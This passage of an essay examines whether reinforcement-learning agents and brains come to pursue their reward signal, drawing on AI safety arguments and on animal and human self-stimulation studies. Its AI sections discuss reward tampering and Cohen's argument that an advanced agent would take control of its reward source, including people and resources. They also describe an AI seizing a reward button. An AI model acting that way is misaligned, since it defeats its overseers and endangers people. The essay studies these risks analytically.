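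Current-function agents can still tamper with the inputs to their reward function. In another version of the grid world, the agent can attach pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, which increases its reward if the reward function counts the diamonds in view. Everitt and colleagues give virtual reality as a human example, since people build headsets partly to make their own reward systems respond as if they were somewhere more interesting.

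Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward function should score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. Suppose an agent is rewarded for diamonds and sticks a picture of one to its lens. If it remembers doing this, it does not believe there is a diamond in front of it, so it gets no reward. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this approach as the natural way to avoid wireheading, and compares it to a person choosing by what he cares about now, such as his health and his relationships. The agent still needs an accurate model of the world. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair, but the paper notes that this is a much simpler failure than wireheading.

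The reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent may otherwise drift into beliefs that the reward function wrongly counts as success. Further learning can also change how the agent represents a fact, so that the same pattern comes to mean the opposite of what it meant before. This condition is hard for a brain to meet because the genome has to specify the innate drives before the person has learned anything about the world.

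A tea robot with a belief-based reward function cares about the world by the definition used here, because it wants someone to have tea regardless of the signal it will receive. But preventing an agent from tampering with its reward does not give it good goals, and the robot might still flood the kitchen to fill one more cup. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent with any fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, because human preferences are too complex to write down.

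### Would an advanced agent intervene in its reward?

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published an argument about agents that have to find out where their reward comes from. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explained it with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

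Two models fit all the rewards the agent has received so far. In what Cohen calls the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent drops the distal model and sets out to maximise the number the camera sees. In the long run, the best way to do this is to control anything that might ever stop the camera from seeing a high number, from human engineers to comets. Cohen expects such an agent to take the energy that people need to grow food. The Decoder states that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent would probably be incompatible with human survival.

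The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* mentions two assumptions behind this conclusion, but Cohen lists six:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human being would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so seeks information that is worth the cost.
3. It does not begin with a strong bias against the proximal model.
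4. Experiments to tell the models apart are cheap.
5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, some plan for taking control of its reward will probably work.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

The assumptions about winning and taking control concern whether people could stop the agent. Only the first four bear on whether it would come to pursue its signal, and Cohen himself gives exceptions to three of them. He has designed a pessimistic agent that departs from the usual rational planning by judging each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts, so it avoids trying anything very new. An agent that has seen only chessboards will find it much simpler to suppose that reward comes from winning than that it is running on a computer on Earth that somebody could tamper with. And an agent that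 cares only about its next few rewards may find that any experiment is not worth the reward it would give up.

Human adults do not obviously fit any of these exceptions. They plan for retirement, try new things, and can read about dopamine. A small child may be like the chess player, since she knows about milk and faces long before she hears of neurons. But this does not explain why an adult who knows how cocaine works still refuses it.

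Cohen's interviewer raises a more basic objection, taken from Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward may shape an agent without the agent seeking it. A breeder might pick the best dog from every litter for many generations, and none of the dogs would know there was a competition. Cohen answers with an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it must quickly work out what counts as success in each game. It therefore has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can then interfere with that observation.

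Cohen is right that an agent like this has to pay attention to the score. But a person playing a new game also uses the score to find out what she is supposed to do, and she doesn't usually conclude that she should tape a bigger number to the screen. The paper test has the same weakness. A current-function agent could learn from it exactly what causes its signal and still go back to making tea. Learning this changes what the agent pursues only if it was already aiming at whatever causes the signal.

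When others say that a chess program just wants to win, Cohen says it believes that reward comes from winning. He regards the two descriptions as equivalent, but prefers his own because it makes clear that the program must have an enormous bias towards the distal model. If a mother refuses a pill that would make her think her child was safe, his description implies that she has such a bias, and that it is strong enough to survive everything she learns about her brain. That bias would be a good candidate for the special mechanism. On the current-function description, she doesn't need the bias, because she can accept that the pill would produce the signal and still not want to take it.

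The interviewers also pointed out that evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet most people do not care about it directly. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and works only through real lives, so it has not adapted people to recent inventions such as sperm banks, whereas a computer can train an agent on imagined situations. This may explain why people do not maximise their number of descendants, but it does not explain why they turn down reward itself, which their brains have received all their lives.

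### From ideal planners to brains

All of these arguments are about ideal planners. AIXI is incomputable. Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. Everitt and colleagues use diagrams of what can influence what. With these they can prove that an agent has no incentive to tamper, but not that it has one, so they claim only that a standard RL agent "may" have one. A limited agent might never discover that tampering would bring more reward.

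Whether an ideal planner pursues its own reward signal depends mainly on whether it scores the future with its present reward function, and on whether that function responds to its beliefs about the world or only to its inputs. A brain does not clearly have either design. If Byrnes is right that people cannot query their reward function in advance, a person cannot calculate R₀(s₁) for a plan she has not tried and has to use her value function instead. If that function has come to track the signal she expects to receive, she should behave like a signal maximiser and want the drug as soon as she understands what it does. She should behave like the robot that makes tea if her value function has instead come to track her daughter's safety. Both are mathematically possible, so only evidence about how brains learn and choose can show which agent people resemble.

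## How can learning from reward produce a desire for something other than reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a value function that learns only from reward does not necessarily learn to value reward. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which Cohen's interviewer drew on, gives the example of a woman who goes for pizza with friends after work. When she takes a bite, the taste triggers a reward signal, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite: that it would be fun to see her friends, that the pizza shop was nearby, that it was time to get out her wallet. She becomes more likely to think and act that way on similar evenings. Because none of those thoughts was about reward, she gains no desire for reward.

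Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which has pleasant associations, with "cognition-updater", because the signal changes how the learner thinks. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot later works out that the button strengthens whatever it has just been doing. If it already cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press the button instead of picking up rubbish. Turner thinks people usually refuse to wirehead for the same reason.

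Turner allows that some learners will want reward. If the woman had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and enough evenings like that could make her seek reward for its own sake. He believes most people are a little like this. He guesses that most would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry.

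Some RL algorithms provably find the behaviour that brings the most reward, but the proofs assume that the learner either knows the reward in every situation or keeps trying everything. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly passes the value of each situation back to the situations that lead to it, until the estimates settle. If there were a hugely rewarding drug on the other side of the world, its value would eventually spread back to the learner's current situation, and the learner would set off to get it. A real creature couldn't find the drug by trying every possible action, because doing so would soon kill it.

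Another objection is that training favours whatever gets reward, and so should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training equally favours anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets its reward at the only red object in a maze, training favours seeking reward, the goal and red things to the same degree, so the history of rewards cannot determine which of these the agent will come to want.

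Turner mainly analysed model-free algorithms, which adjust an agent's tendencies to act without giving it a model of the world. He expected similar conclusions for many planning agents, though he accepted that AIXI would pursue its reward. People do plan, as the woman who moved her chair did, so the argument must also cover learners that imagine the consequences of their actions.

### A planner and an editor

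Byrnes offers an answer in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He divides a model-based RL agent into two parts. One part makes plans and acts on its desires, though it starts life with none. The other, which he calls a "little demon", edits those desires. It compares the reward signal with how desirable the first part finds what is happening, and adjusts the desires to narrow any gap.

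The editor doesn't understand the world or what any desire is about, so it has to follow a rule of thumb, such as making whatever the planner is currently thinking about more or less attractive. In RL terms, the planner's desires are its value function and its learned predictions of reward, and the editor is the rule that updates them after a reward prediction error.

The editor keeps bringing the desires into line with the reward signal, so the editor and planner together tend to get more reward over time. But the planner chooses based only on its desires. These attach to things in its model of the world, such as candy, chairs and friends. The reward signal can also be one of these things, since a person can read about dopamine, the brain chemical that many neuroscientists associate with reward prediction errors. Byrnes therefore thinks an agent could come to want the signal itself. He says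 timing, any built-in bias about what gets the credit, and which predictor the agent learned first all affect how strong this desire will be.

### Timing

If credit goes mainly to whatever was on the agent's mind just before a prediction error, the reward signal is a poor candidate for credit because it arrives at the same time as the error. The taste of candy is a better candidate because it comes slightly earlier.

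In *Reward button alignment*, a 2025 post, Byrnes imagines engineers who connect an AI's reward function to a button on the wall. If the AI can watch someone press the button, each press is a conspicuous event just before a reward, and the AI will come to want presses. But suppose the engineers hide the button. They pause the AI whenever it sends an email, read the email, give it a score, and deliver the reward as they restart the AI. From the AI's point of view, the reward comes with sending the email. Byrnes expects that sending a good email would then feel satisfying in itself, as swallowing food does to a hungry person. People decide the reward in both versions, but the AI ends up wanting different things because it notices different things just before the reward arrives. (Byrnes does not recommend either design. He expects that a powerful AI that wanted button presses would try to seize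 the button.)

Timing can explain why people do not grow up wanting a particular pattern of brain activity, but it does less to rule out a desire to feel good. Children know about nice feelings from early on, even though they know nothing about dopamine. A child who is about to eat candy can think "this is going to be nice" a second before it is, and that thought can get credit as easily as the candy can.

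### Finders keepers

Byrnes calls his next consideration "finders keepers". A child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards. Years later, she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same rewards. Because candy already predicts them well, there is no prediction error to correct, so this new knowledge doesn't give her a new desire.

A small calculation shows how this works. Consider an agent that gets a reward of 1 whenever someone presses a button it can see. If nothing else of value follows the press, the temporal-difference rule from earlier reduces to

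new V = old V + α × (r − old V)

With a learning rate α of 0.5, the value of a press goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and after ten presses it is about 0.999.

Now the agent discovers that a wire runs from the button to its reward circuit. To calculate what happens when it thinks about the button and the wire together, we need a rule for several cues at once. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed the standard one in 1972. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call it by far the most influential of the early models in which prediction errors drive learning. In a simplified form, the rule for each cue *i* that is present is

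new V(i) = old V(i) + αᵢ × (r − sum of the old values of all the cues present)

All the cues share one prediction error, so when one cue already predicts the reward, little error remains to raise the value of the others. At the eleventh press, the error is about 0.001 and the wire's value rises by about 0.0005. The agent therefore hardly values the wire, even though it knows exactly what the wire does.

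Suppose the agent then breaks into the wall for some unrelated reason, shorts the wire, and receives a reward of 5. The button is not involved this time, so the error is almost 5 and the value of shorting the wire rises to about 2.5, which is already higher than the button's value. Doing it again would raise the value to 3.75. Byrnes accepts this consequence and says that an agent that shorted the wire would get "addicted" to it.

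The order of events matters a great deal here, as the commenter in the 2025 thread suspected. He asked whether the agent would still ignore the wire if it had known from the start that buttons are often connected to wires. Byrnes replied that he was assuming an agent that knew this and had a drawer full of similar buttons at home. But if the agent is thinking about the wire when it first presses the button, and both cues have a learning rate of 0.5, then each gains 0.5. Together they predict the reward perfectly, so the error disappears and the wire permanently keeps half of the credit.

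Finders keepers does not apply in that case, because neither cue came first. Byrnes could answer that knowing about wires is different from thinking about them, and that a visible press is far more noticeable than a wire behind a wall. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can represent this by giving the wire a lower learning rate. With learning rates of 0.1 for the wire and 0.5 for the button, their values approach 0.17 and 0.83. This agent mostly wants the button and slightly wants the wire, which is roughly what Byrnes means by a weak wireheading drive.

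### Blocking in rats and monkeys

Animals show something like finders keepers, which psychologists call blocking. The psychologist Leon Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, described experiments in which hungry rats pressed a bar for food. From time to time a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended with a brief electric shock. A rat that expects a shock presses the bar less, so Kamin scored each rat by dividing its presses during the signal by its total presses during the signal and the three minutes before it. A score of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing altogether during the signal.

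He then tested how the rats reacted to the light on its own:

| Training before the test | Median score for the light alone |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 times | 0.05 |
| Noise alone 16 times, then noise and light together 8 times | 0.45 |
| Noise alone, 24 times | 0.44 |
| As in the second row, but with a shock four times as strong once the light was added | 0.14 |
| Noise alone 8 times, then noise and light together 8 times, with the stronger shock throughout | 0.36 |

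Rats with no earlier training learned to fear the light after eight shocks. But rats that had already learned about the noise reacted to the light almost exactly like rats that had never been shocked with it. They had noticed the light, because they pressed the bar a little more than before when it was first added to the noise. A more sensitive test showed that they had also learned slightly from that first pairing, but it detected no further learning from the next seven.

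Kamin suggested that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. His results with a stronger shock support this. Blocking still occurred when rats had received the strong shock all along, but a sudden increase from the weak shock to the strong one largely removed it. The increase corresponds to the agent's discovery that shorting the wire brings a reward of 5 instead of 1. Finders keepers therefore protects an agent from wanting the wire only if the wire has never given it more reward than it expected.

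Kamin also trained rats on the light and a noise together from the start. With a loud noise they learned to fear both, scoring 0.05 for the light and 0.25 for the noise. With a faint noise the scores were 0.03 and 0.42, so nearly all the credit went to the light, as it does to the visible button in the calculation above. But when the shock was four times as strong, the rats learned to fear even the faint noise. A powerful enough outcome can apparently make a learner credit things it would otherwise overlook, so an inconspicuous cause of a very large reward might become attractive.

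Kamin's rats were learning about pain, but Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz tested blocking with reward in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory* (2001), recording the dopamine neurons of monkeys as they learned. The monkeys first learned that juice followed one picture and not another. The experimenters then added a new picture to each and gave juice after both pairs. The monkeys already expected juice after the first pair, so it was a surprise only after the second.

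Later the monkeys saw each new picture alone. They looked at both, but they typically licked for 323 milliseconds at the one that had come with surprising juice and not at all at the other. Of the 85 neurons the team tested, 39 responded only to the picture that had come with surprising juice, 16 responded to both, and none responded only to the other. The neurons also reacted more often to the juice itself when it was a surprise. These results fit the idea that dopamine drives learning only when a prediction is wrong, but they are correlations, so they cannot show that dopamine caused the learning.

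*A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that produced the error signal artificially, by using light to activate dopamine neurons in rats. The researchers activated these neurons just as an expected reward arrived, during the stage when blocking would normally occur. The reward was no better than before, but the rats still learned about the new cue. The researchers found that the burst of activity was enough to cause a lasting increase in how much the rats sought the reward when they encountered the cue.

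The brain stimulation therefore led the rats to start responding to something in their cage, as Byrnes's account predicts. It could change what they sought even if they were not seeking the stimulation itself.

Other experiments suggest that dopamine does more than raise and lower values. When Chang, Gardner and colleagues suppressed brief bursts of dopamine in rats, the animals failed to learn even from a change in flavour that made the reward neither better nor worse (*Optogenetic blockade of dopamine transients prevents learning induced by changes in reward*, 2017). Keiflin and colleagues (2019) found that activating dopamine neurons helped rats learn which reward was coming. In the three experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), cues that came before stimulation of dopamine neurons gained no value, but the rats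 learned which events followed the cues. Dudhabhate and Costa add that the activity of many dopamine neurons does not resemble a reward prediction error.

These results show that the editor is too simple a description of the brain, whose version seems to update the planner's model of the world as well as its desires. This may help Byrnes in one respect, because a rat that has learned that a light leads to a sucrose pellet, and wants the pellet, is pursuing an object in the world. But it also means that blocking a value does not guarantee that the planner stays ignorant of facts it could use. The agent with the button may give the wire a value of almost zero and still know that shorting it would bring a reward of 5.

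### A preference for simple causes

Finally, Byrnes suggests that brains may have a built-in tendency to give credit to simple sensory patterns before abstract ideas. He bases this on the amygdala, a region deep in the brain whose predictions he thinks depend on fairly simple sensory patterns, while parts of the prefrontal cortex can draw on more abstract knowledge. He admits he is confused about the details.

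If he is right, people should be slow to want "activity in my dopamine neurons", which most of them know about only from reading. But for the same reason, they should be slow to care about a famine in another country, which they also know about mostly from reading. A feeling of warmth or sweetness, however, is about as simple as a sensory pattern gets. The tendency he describes would therefore discourage wireheading by people who think about their neurons but encourage a taste for pleasant experiences, so it does little to explain why anyone would refuse Nozick's machine.

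### The untried drug

The commenter thought that any scheme for fixing an agent's attention on the button would be "awfully delicate". A stupid agent would be happy to watch videos of someone pressing the button. A cleverer one would insist on the real button. An even cleverer one would notice the wire, follow it to its own reward circuit, and want that instead. He saw nothing that would make the agent stop at the button.

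Byrnes thinks that the agent will lose interest in the video after watching it and getting no reward. He compares the agent to a woman who has always loved jazz but has become depressed. She puts on a record, does not enjoy it, and probably does not bother again.

If the agent tried the wire, it would get the reward, so experience would not teach it to avoid the wire. Byrnes's answer is the same as for addictive drugs, that the agent judges the plan with the value function it had before trying it. That function gives the button a value of about 1 and the wire almost nothing. Breaking the circuit would ruin the best thing in the agent's world and also stop it caring about the button. The agent can know that a reward of 5 would follow without seeing that as a reason to act. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes accordingly tells the engineers that they must give the AI a few "hits", because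 describing the button to it is not enough.

Whether this answer is satisfactory depends on what a value function is. Textbooks define it as an estimate of future reward. By that definition the agent is mistaken, because it estimates the wire's reward at 0 when it is actually 5, and a more intelligent agent should make fewer mistakes. For Byrnes, the value function is what the agent wants, so wanting the button is no more a mistake than preferring chocolate to strawberry. The commenter's prediction that more intelligent agents will move towards the wire depends on the textbook definition. He would be right about an agent built to improve its estimates of reward by every available means, but an agent that adjusts its wants only after actual rewards might never try the wire, however much it knew.

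Such an agent is safe only until it first experiences wireheading. Byrnes calls wireheading an attractor, a state that a learner tends to stay in once it gets there. He thinks a few experiences would be enough, just as one delicious meal can make a person go to great trouble to return to a restaurant. An agent that tries things at random will therefore probably end up wireheading eventually. So may one that first experiences it by accident, like a patient given a strong painkiller in hospital. Part of the explanation must be that the agent refuses to experiment, but a curious learner will not refuse everything.

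### Predicting a reward without trying it

Byrnes's own design creates a further difficulty. In addition to its value function, his agent has a reward model, which is a learned prediction of the reward at each step. He says the planner can imagine a series of events, find a place where the two disagree, and change one to match the other. The agent's desires can therefore change without anything happening in the world. If the reward model predicts a reward of 5 for shorting the wire, the agent can come to value shorting it just by imagining it, and then set off to break into the wall.

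What the model predicts depends on which features of the world it uses. Say that each press sends one unit of current through the wire, and that shorting the wire sends five. Two possible reward models fit everything that has happened so far:

| What the reward model uses | Predicted reward for a press | Predicted reward for shorting the wire |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the button goes down | 1 | 0 |
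| How much current flows | 1 | 5 |

These resemble the two models that Cohen's agent considered when it wondered whether its reward came from the box or the camera. An agent that learned the button model first would have no prediction error to make it change. But this protection is weaker than it was in the Rescorla-Wagner calculation, because an intelligent agent may look for a better explanation without waiting for an error, for example by reading the wiring diagram.

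Animals can come to want things from indirect evidence. In sensory preconditioning, an experimenter first plays a tone and then shows a light, with no reward, and later pairs the light with food. When the tone sounds again, the animal often looks for food, though it has never received any after the tone. Similarly, people can want to eat at a new restaurant because they heard it is good. So an agent can value something it has never tried.

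Byrnes still has a reasonable defence. The animal in these experiments already wants food and has only learned a new way to find it. His account of hunger and salt is similar. When a person considers a plan, learned circuits predict its bodily effects, such as whether she will salivate, tense up or cringe. Older parts of the brain then weigh these predictions according to what her body needs. The idea of a salty cracker can therefore become more attractive when she is short of salt, without any new experience of crackers. Byrnes cites salt-starved rats as an example of this adjustment. But these circuits predict salt, and none of his examples is a circuit that predicts the reward signal itself. A person who reads that cocaine increases dopamine has learned a fact about neurons, but that knowledge may have no way to affect the predictions that make a plan attractive.

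A description can sometimes be enough to make someone want a drug, though. Everyone who has become addicted to a drug first took it before it had changed what they wanted. Some were curious or wanted to please their friends, but others had heard that it felt wonderful. That idea is attractive because wonderful feelings have accompanied rewards since childhood. Byrnes is therefore probably wrong if he means that an untried drug cannot appeal to someone who understands it. But people also value other things, and most seem to refuse a drug if taking it would mean losing their family or their work. More people accept when they would lose nothing, as with the mood-improving pill in Hindriks and Douven's survey.

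On this evidence, ordinary learning from reward can produce a creature that wants many things more than it wants reward, but it is less clear that these will be the right things. *Reward button alignment* says that an AI that wanted button presses might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or make more buttons. Each would be a natural extension of what the AI had learned, and Byrnes says it is always hard to predict how a learned function will apply to unfamiliar cases.

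A mother's desires could also extend in more than one way. For years, her daughter has usually been safe when the mother believed she was, and the same rewards have followed both the safety and the belief. Cases where the belief is false don't clearly separate the two. If her daughter says on the phone that all is well, and the mother later learns that this was a lie, she becomes distressed only when she learns it. Her history of rewards is therefore as consistent with wanting never to find out that her daughter is unsafe as it is with wanting her daughter to be safe.

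## What happens when animals and people can stimulate their own reward systems?

Byrnes predicts that someone who has only heard about wireheading may never be drawn to it, but would be after trying it a few times. Researchers have been able to study such experiences since 1954, when the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner published *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. The paper described rats that pressed a lever to send a small current into their own brains. One rat pressed more than 7,500 times in twelve hours, and almost stopped when the experimenters turned the current off.

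The effect depends on where the electrode is. In another early experiment, rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 of 76 electrode sites and avoided stimulation at 11. The other 29 had no effect on motivation. Many later experiments stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that passes through the hypothalamus. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats will run uphill over hurdles or endure shocks from an electrified grid to reach a lever that stimulates this tract, and some press it for 24 hours or more until they drop from exhaustion. The same review repeats an unpublished story in which a macaque would not let go of its switch, and a mechanic eventually pulled it away with a motor built to retract an aeroplane's landing gear.

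### The rats that stopped eating

Rats starved themselves in an experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and J. Lindy (1965), but under special conditions. They could earn food for only one hour a day, and during that hour a second lever offered brain stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the hour stimulating themselves, to the point of starvation, while rats with electrodes in the septal area did not. A teaching sheet from ENS Lyon gives the more general, popular version of these experiments, in which a rat that discovers the lever no longer takes the time to eat.

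A year earlier, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had given rats food, water and stimulation around the clock. Those rats pressed the lever a great deal for weeks, but they also ate, slept and kept up their weight. The starving rats therefore had not lost interest in food altogether. They could eat only when stimulation was also available, and they preferred the stimulation, which is still remarkable in a hungry animal.

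Direct stimulation also doesn't satiate animals the way ordinary rewards do. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) let mice press a lever for a laser that activated their dopamine neurons. The mice did not slow down, whereas mice pressing for food do as they become full. A full stomach makes the next pellet less rewarding because the reward function depends on what the body needs. The laser acts after the reward has been calculated, so earlier bursts do not make the next one less rewarding.

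### When the cage contains something else

In most of these experiments, the lever was the only interesting thing in the cage. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats an alternative. One lever delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats could try each lever twice before making eight choices between them. Of the rats given this choice, 94% preferred saccharin. They showed this preference by the second day, and on average they chose cocaine about 16% of the time.

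The researchers then changed the conditions to see whether cocaine could win:

- They raised the dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. The preference for saccharin did not change.
- They delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds. The preference weakened slightly but did not reverse.
- They raised the price of a reward from two presses to eight. The preference grew stronger.
- They let 11 rats take cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, and the rats' daily intake more than tripled. None of the 11 then preferred cocaine.

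These results are hard to reconcile with a well-known mathematical account of addiction. In the temporal-difference rule, a reward stops raising an estimate once the learner fully expects it. In 2004 David Redish, a neuroscientist, proposed that cocaine is an exception because it increases dopamine directly, producing a positive error however well the animal predicts the dose. If every dose produces an error of at least *D* and the learning rate is *α*, the drug's value after *n* doses is at least *αDn*, which grows without limit. With *α* at 0.2 and *D* at 1, cocaine would overtake a sweet drink worth 5 by the 26th dose. These numbers are arbitrary, but cocaine would eventually overtake the drink with any positive values. Yet the 11 heavy users switched to saccharin despite taking dozens of doses a day.

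The rats also did not simply choose whatever released the most dopamine. Lenoir and colleagues compared 18 earlier papers and found that cocaine raised dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region important for reward learning, much more than sweet drinks did. They suggest that sweetness may act through other brain signals, such as the brain's own opioids, or that cocaine is less attractive because it also causes stress. The stress explanation fits the inexperienced rats, which took about 49 seconds to try the cocaine lever and six to try the other. It fits the heavy users less well, because they no longer clearly hesitated.

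The experiment shows that access to a drug that acts on the reward system need not crowd out a learner's other wants, even after long use. It does not show that a rat that prefers saccharin to cocaine cares about the world. Saccharin tastes like sugar but doesn't feed the animal, so in a sense both options provide reward without the benefit that usually comes with it, though rats also preferred real sugar to cocaine.

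This is less certain for primates. In earlier experiments, most monkeys preferred high doses of cocaine to food, even while losing a lot of weight. Lenoir and colleagues point out that the food was at most lightly sweetened and sometimes took ten times as much work to get. But in one study with equal conditions, every monkey chose the highest dose of cocaine over a one-gram sugar pellet. Rats also came to prefer cocaine in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010), when the experimenters gradually raised the work required for sweet water to as much as 16 times that for cocaine.

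Social contact can also compete with drugs. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues let rats choose between a drug infusion and opening a door to spend time with another rat. The rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine, according to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019). The result held for both sexes, for different drugs and doses, and for rats that met criteria modelled on the psychiatric definition of addiction. Delaying the social contact or punishing the rat for choosing it weakened the preference.

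Choosing company also seemed to prevent a later increase in craving, which the researchers measured by how often rats pressed for methamphetamine in half an hour. In rats that had simply lost access to the drug, presses rose between the first day and the 45th from about 25 to 38 in females and from about 15 to 32 in males. In rats that had given up the drug for company, presses rose only from about 19 to 27 in females and from about 20 to 25 in males, and NIDA describes this group as showing no sign of the increase.

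These rats may have wanted the other animal, or only the experience of being with it. The door gave them both, so we can't tell from their choice which they wanted. A 2026 experiment suggests that social contact competes with drugs within the same reward system. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, rats learned to work for access to younger rats, and they also worked for artificial stimulation of the neurons that this contact had activated. A reinforcement learner with an innate social reward could behave this way without a separate mechanism to keep it from seeking drugs.

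### Why some animals stop

Animals do not all respond alike when they can stimulate their own reward systems. In 2018, Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues at the University of Geneva let mice press a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons with light, then paired some of the stimulation with a mild electric shock. Of 109 mice, 66 kept pressing the lever and 43 soon gave up. Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) rounds these figures to 60% and 40%.

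Before the shocks, both groups had pressed at similar rates and had worked equally hard when stimulation became harder to get. They differed only when stimulation came with shocks, and the same mice tended to persist in repeated tests over two months. The persistent mice had a stronger connection from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, to the dorsal striatum, which helps control actions. Strengthening this connection in mice that had stopped made them compulsive, and weakening it in persistent mice had the opposite effect.

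Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, found a similar split. They also found that the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps animals detect and react to threats, responded less to the shocks in mice that persisted. Suppressing it in shock-sensitive mice made them behave more like the compulsive mice, and activating it in compulsive mice reduced their self-stimulation. A mouse may therefore persist because the shock deters it less, rather than because it wants the stimulation more.

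The Geneva mice were genetically identical, so inherited differences cannot explain why some stopped. The mice that stopped are therefore unlikely to have had an innate safeguard that the others lacked, although both groups could have inherited the same safeguard and developed it differently. Lüscher's team did not know the cause, but suggested that individual experience may have changed how the mice's genes worked.

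Persistence is less common in some experiments with drugs. *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* describes rats that faced occasional shocks when they sought cocaine. About 20% kept seeking it and the rest stopped, though both groups had taken very similar amounts. These percentages are not directly comparable with those from Geneva because the species, shocks and schedules differed. But Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, had already found that stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to produce compulsive behaviour without any drug.

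### People with a button

Evidence from people with electrodes is much weaker, and some of it comes from unethical experiments. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, implanted electrodes in a 24-year-old gay man known as patient B-19, who had epilepsy and had repeatedly been hospitalized with suicidal depression. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) recounts that Heath used the stimulation in 1972 to try to make him heterosexual, and arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute. Given control of the current, B-19 stimulated himself eagerly and protested when Heath's team disconnected him.

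B-19 had consented, but he was very ill and in the care of Heath, who wanted to change his sexuality. His case is also poor evidence about healthy people. Heath had a stake in the result, and B-19 may have said or done what Heath hoped for. Heath had earlier described varying degrees of sexual arousal in 54 patients whose septal region he stimulated. Researchers still disagree about whether such patients felt pleasure or only craved more stimulation, according to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*.

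*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She soon noticed that it also produced erotic sensations, which grew stronger when she turned up the stimulation. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. Sometimes she begged her family to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the device back.

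Stimulation also weakened her left side, reduced the feeling in it and impaired her verbal abilities. According to chemicalmind's *The Erotic Button*, she had a history of alcohol abuse and had tried many other treatments for her pain. Any of this could have made her more vulnerable, and one patient cannot show how common such a reaction would be. Mind Hacks mentions only one similar later case, a man with Parkinson's disease who became fond of the "morphine like" sensation he got by switching his implant on and off.

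Still, the woman's history fits Byrnes's account of wireheading better than most drug use does. She had agreed to the electrode to relieve pain and discovered its other effect by experience. She then kept using it even though she understood the harm well enough to ask for help.

### Wanting without liking

She kept turning the dial even though she found the stimulation uncomfortable, so pleasure alone may not explain her behaviour. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, told chemicalmind, "No one would sign up for such an electrode if advertised by her description." He has argued for decades that the brain produces "wanting" and "liking" separately. "Liking" is the pleasure of receiving a reward. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a reminder of it, exerts on behaviour, and it can conflict with what a person thinks best. In his account, "wanting" depends on a large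 system that uses dopamine, while "liking" depends on smaller and more fragile circuits.

Removing dopamine can separate liking a reward from wanting it. In 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson described rats that had lost almost all their dopamine. The rats would not eat by themselves, but when experimenters put sugar into their mouths, they still licked their lips as rats do when something tastes good. Apparently they still liked sugar even though they did not want it.

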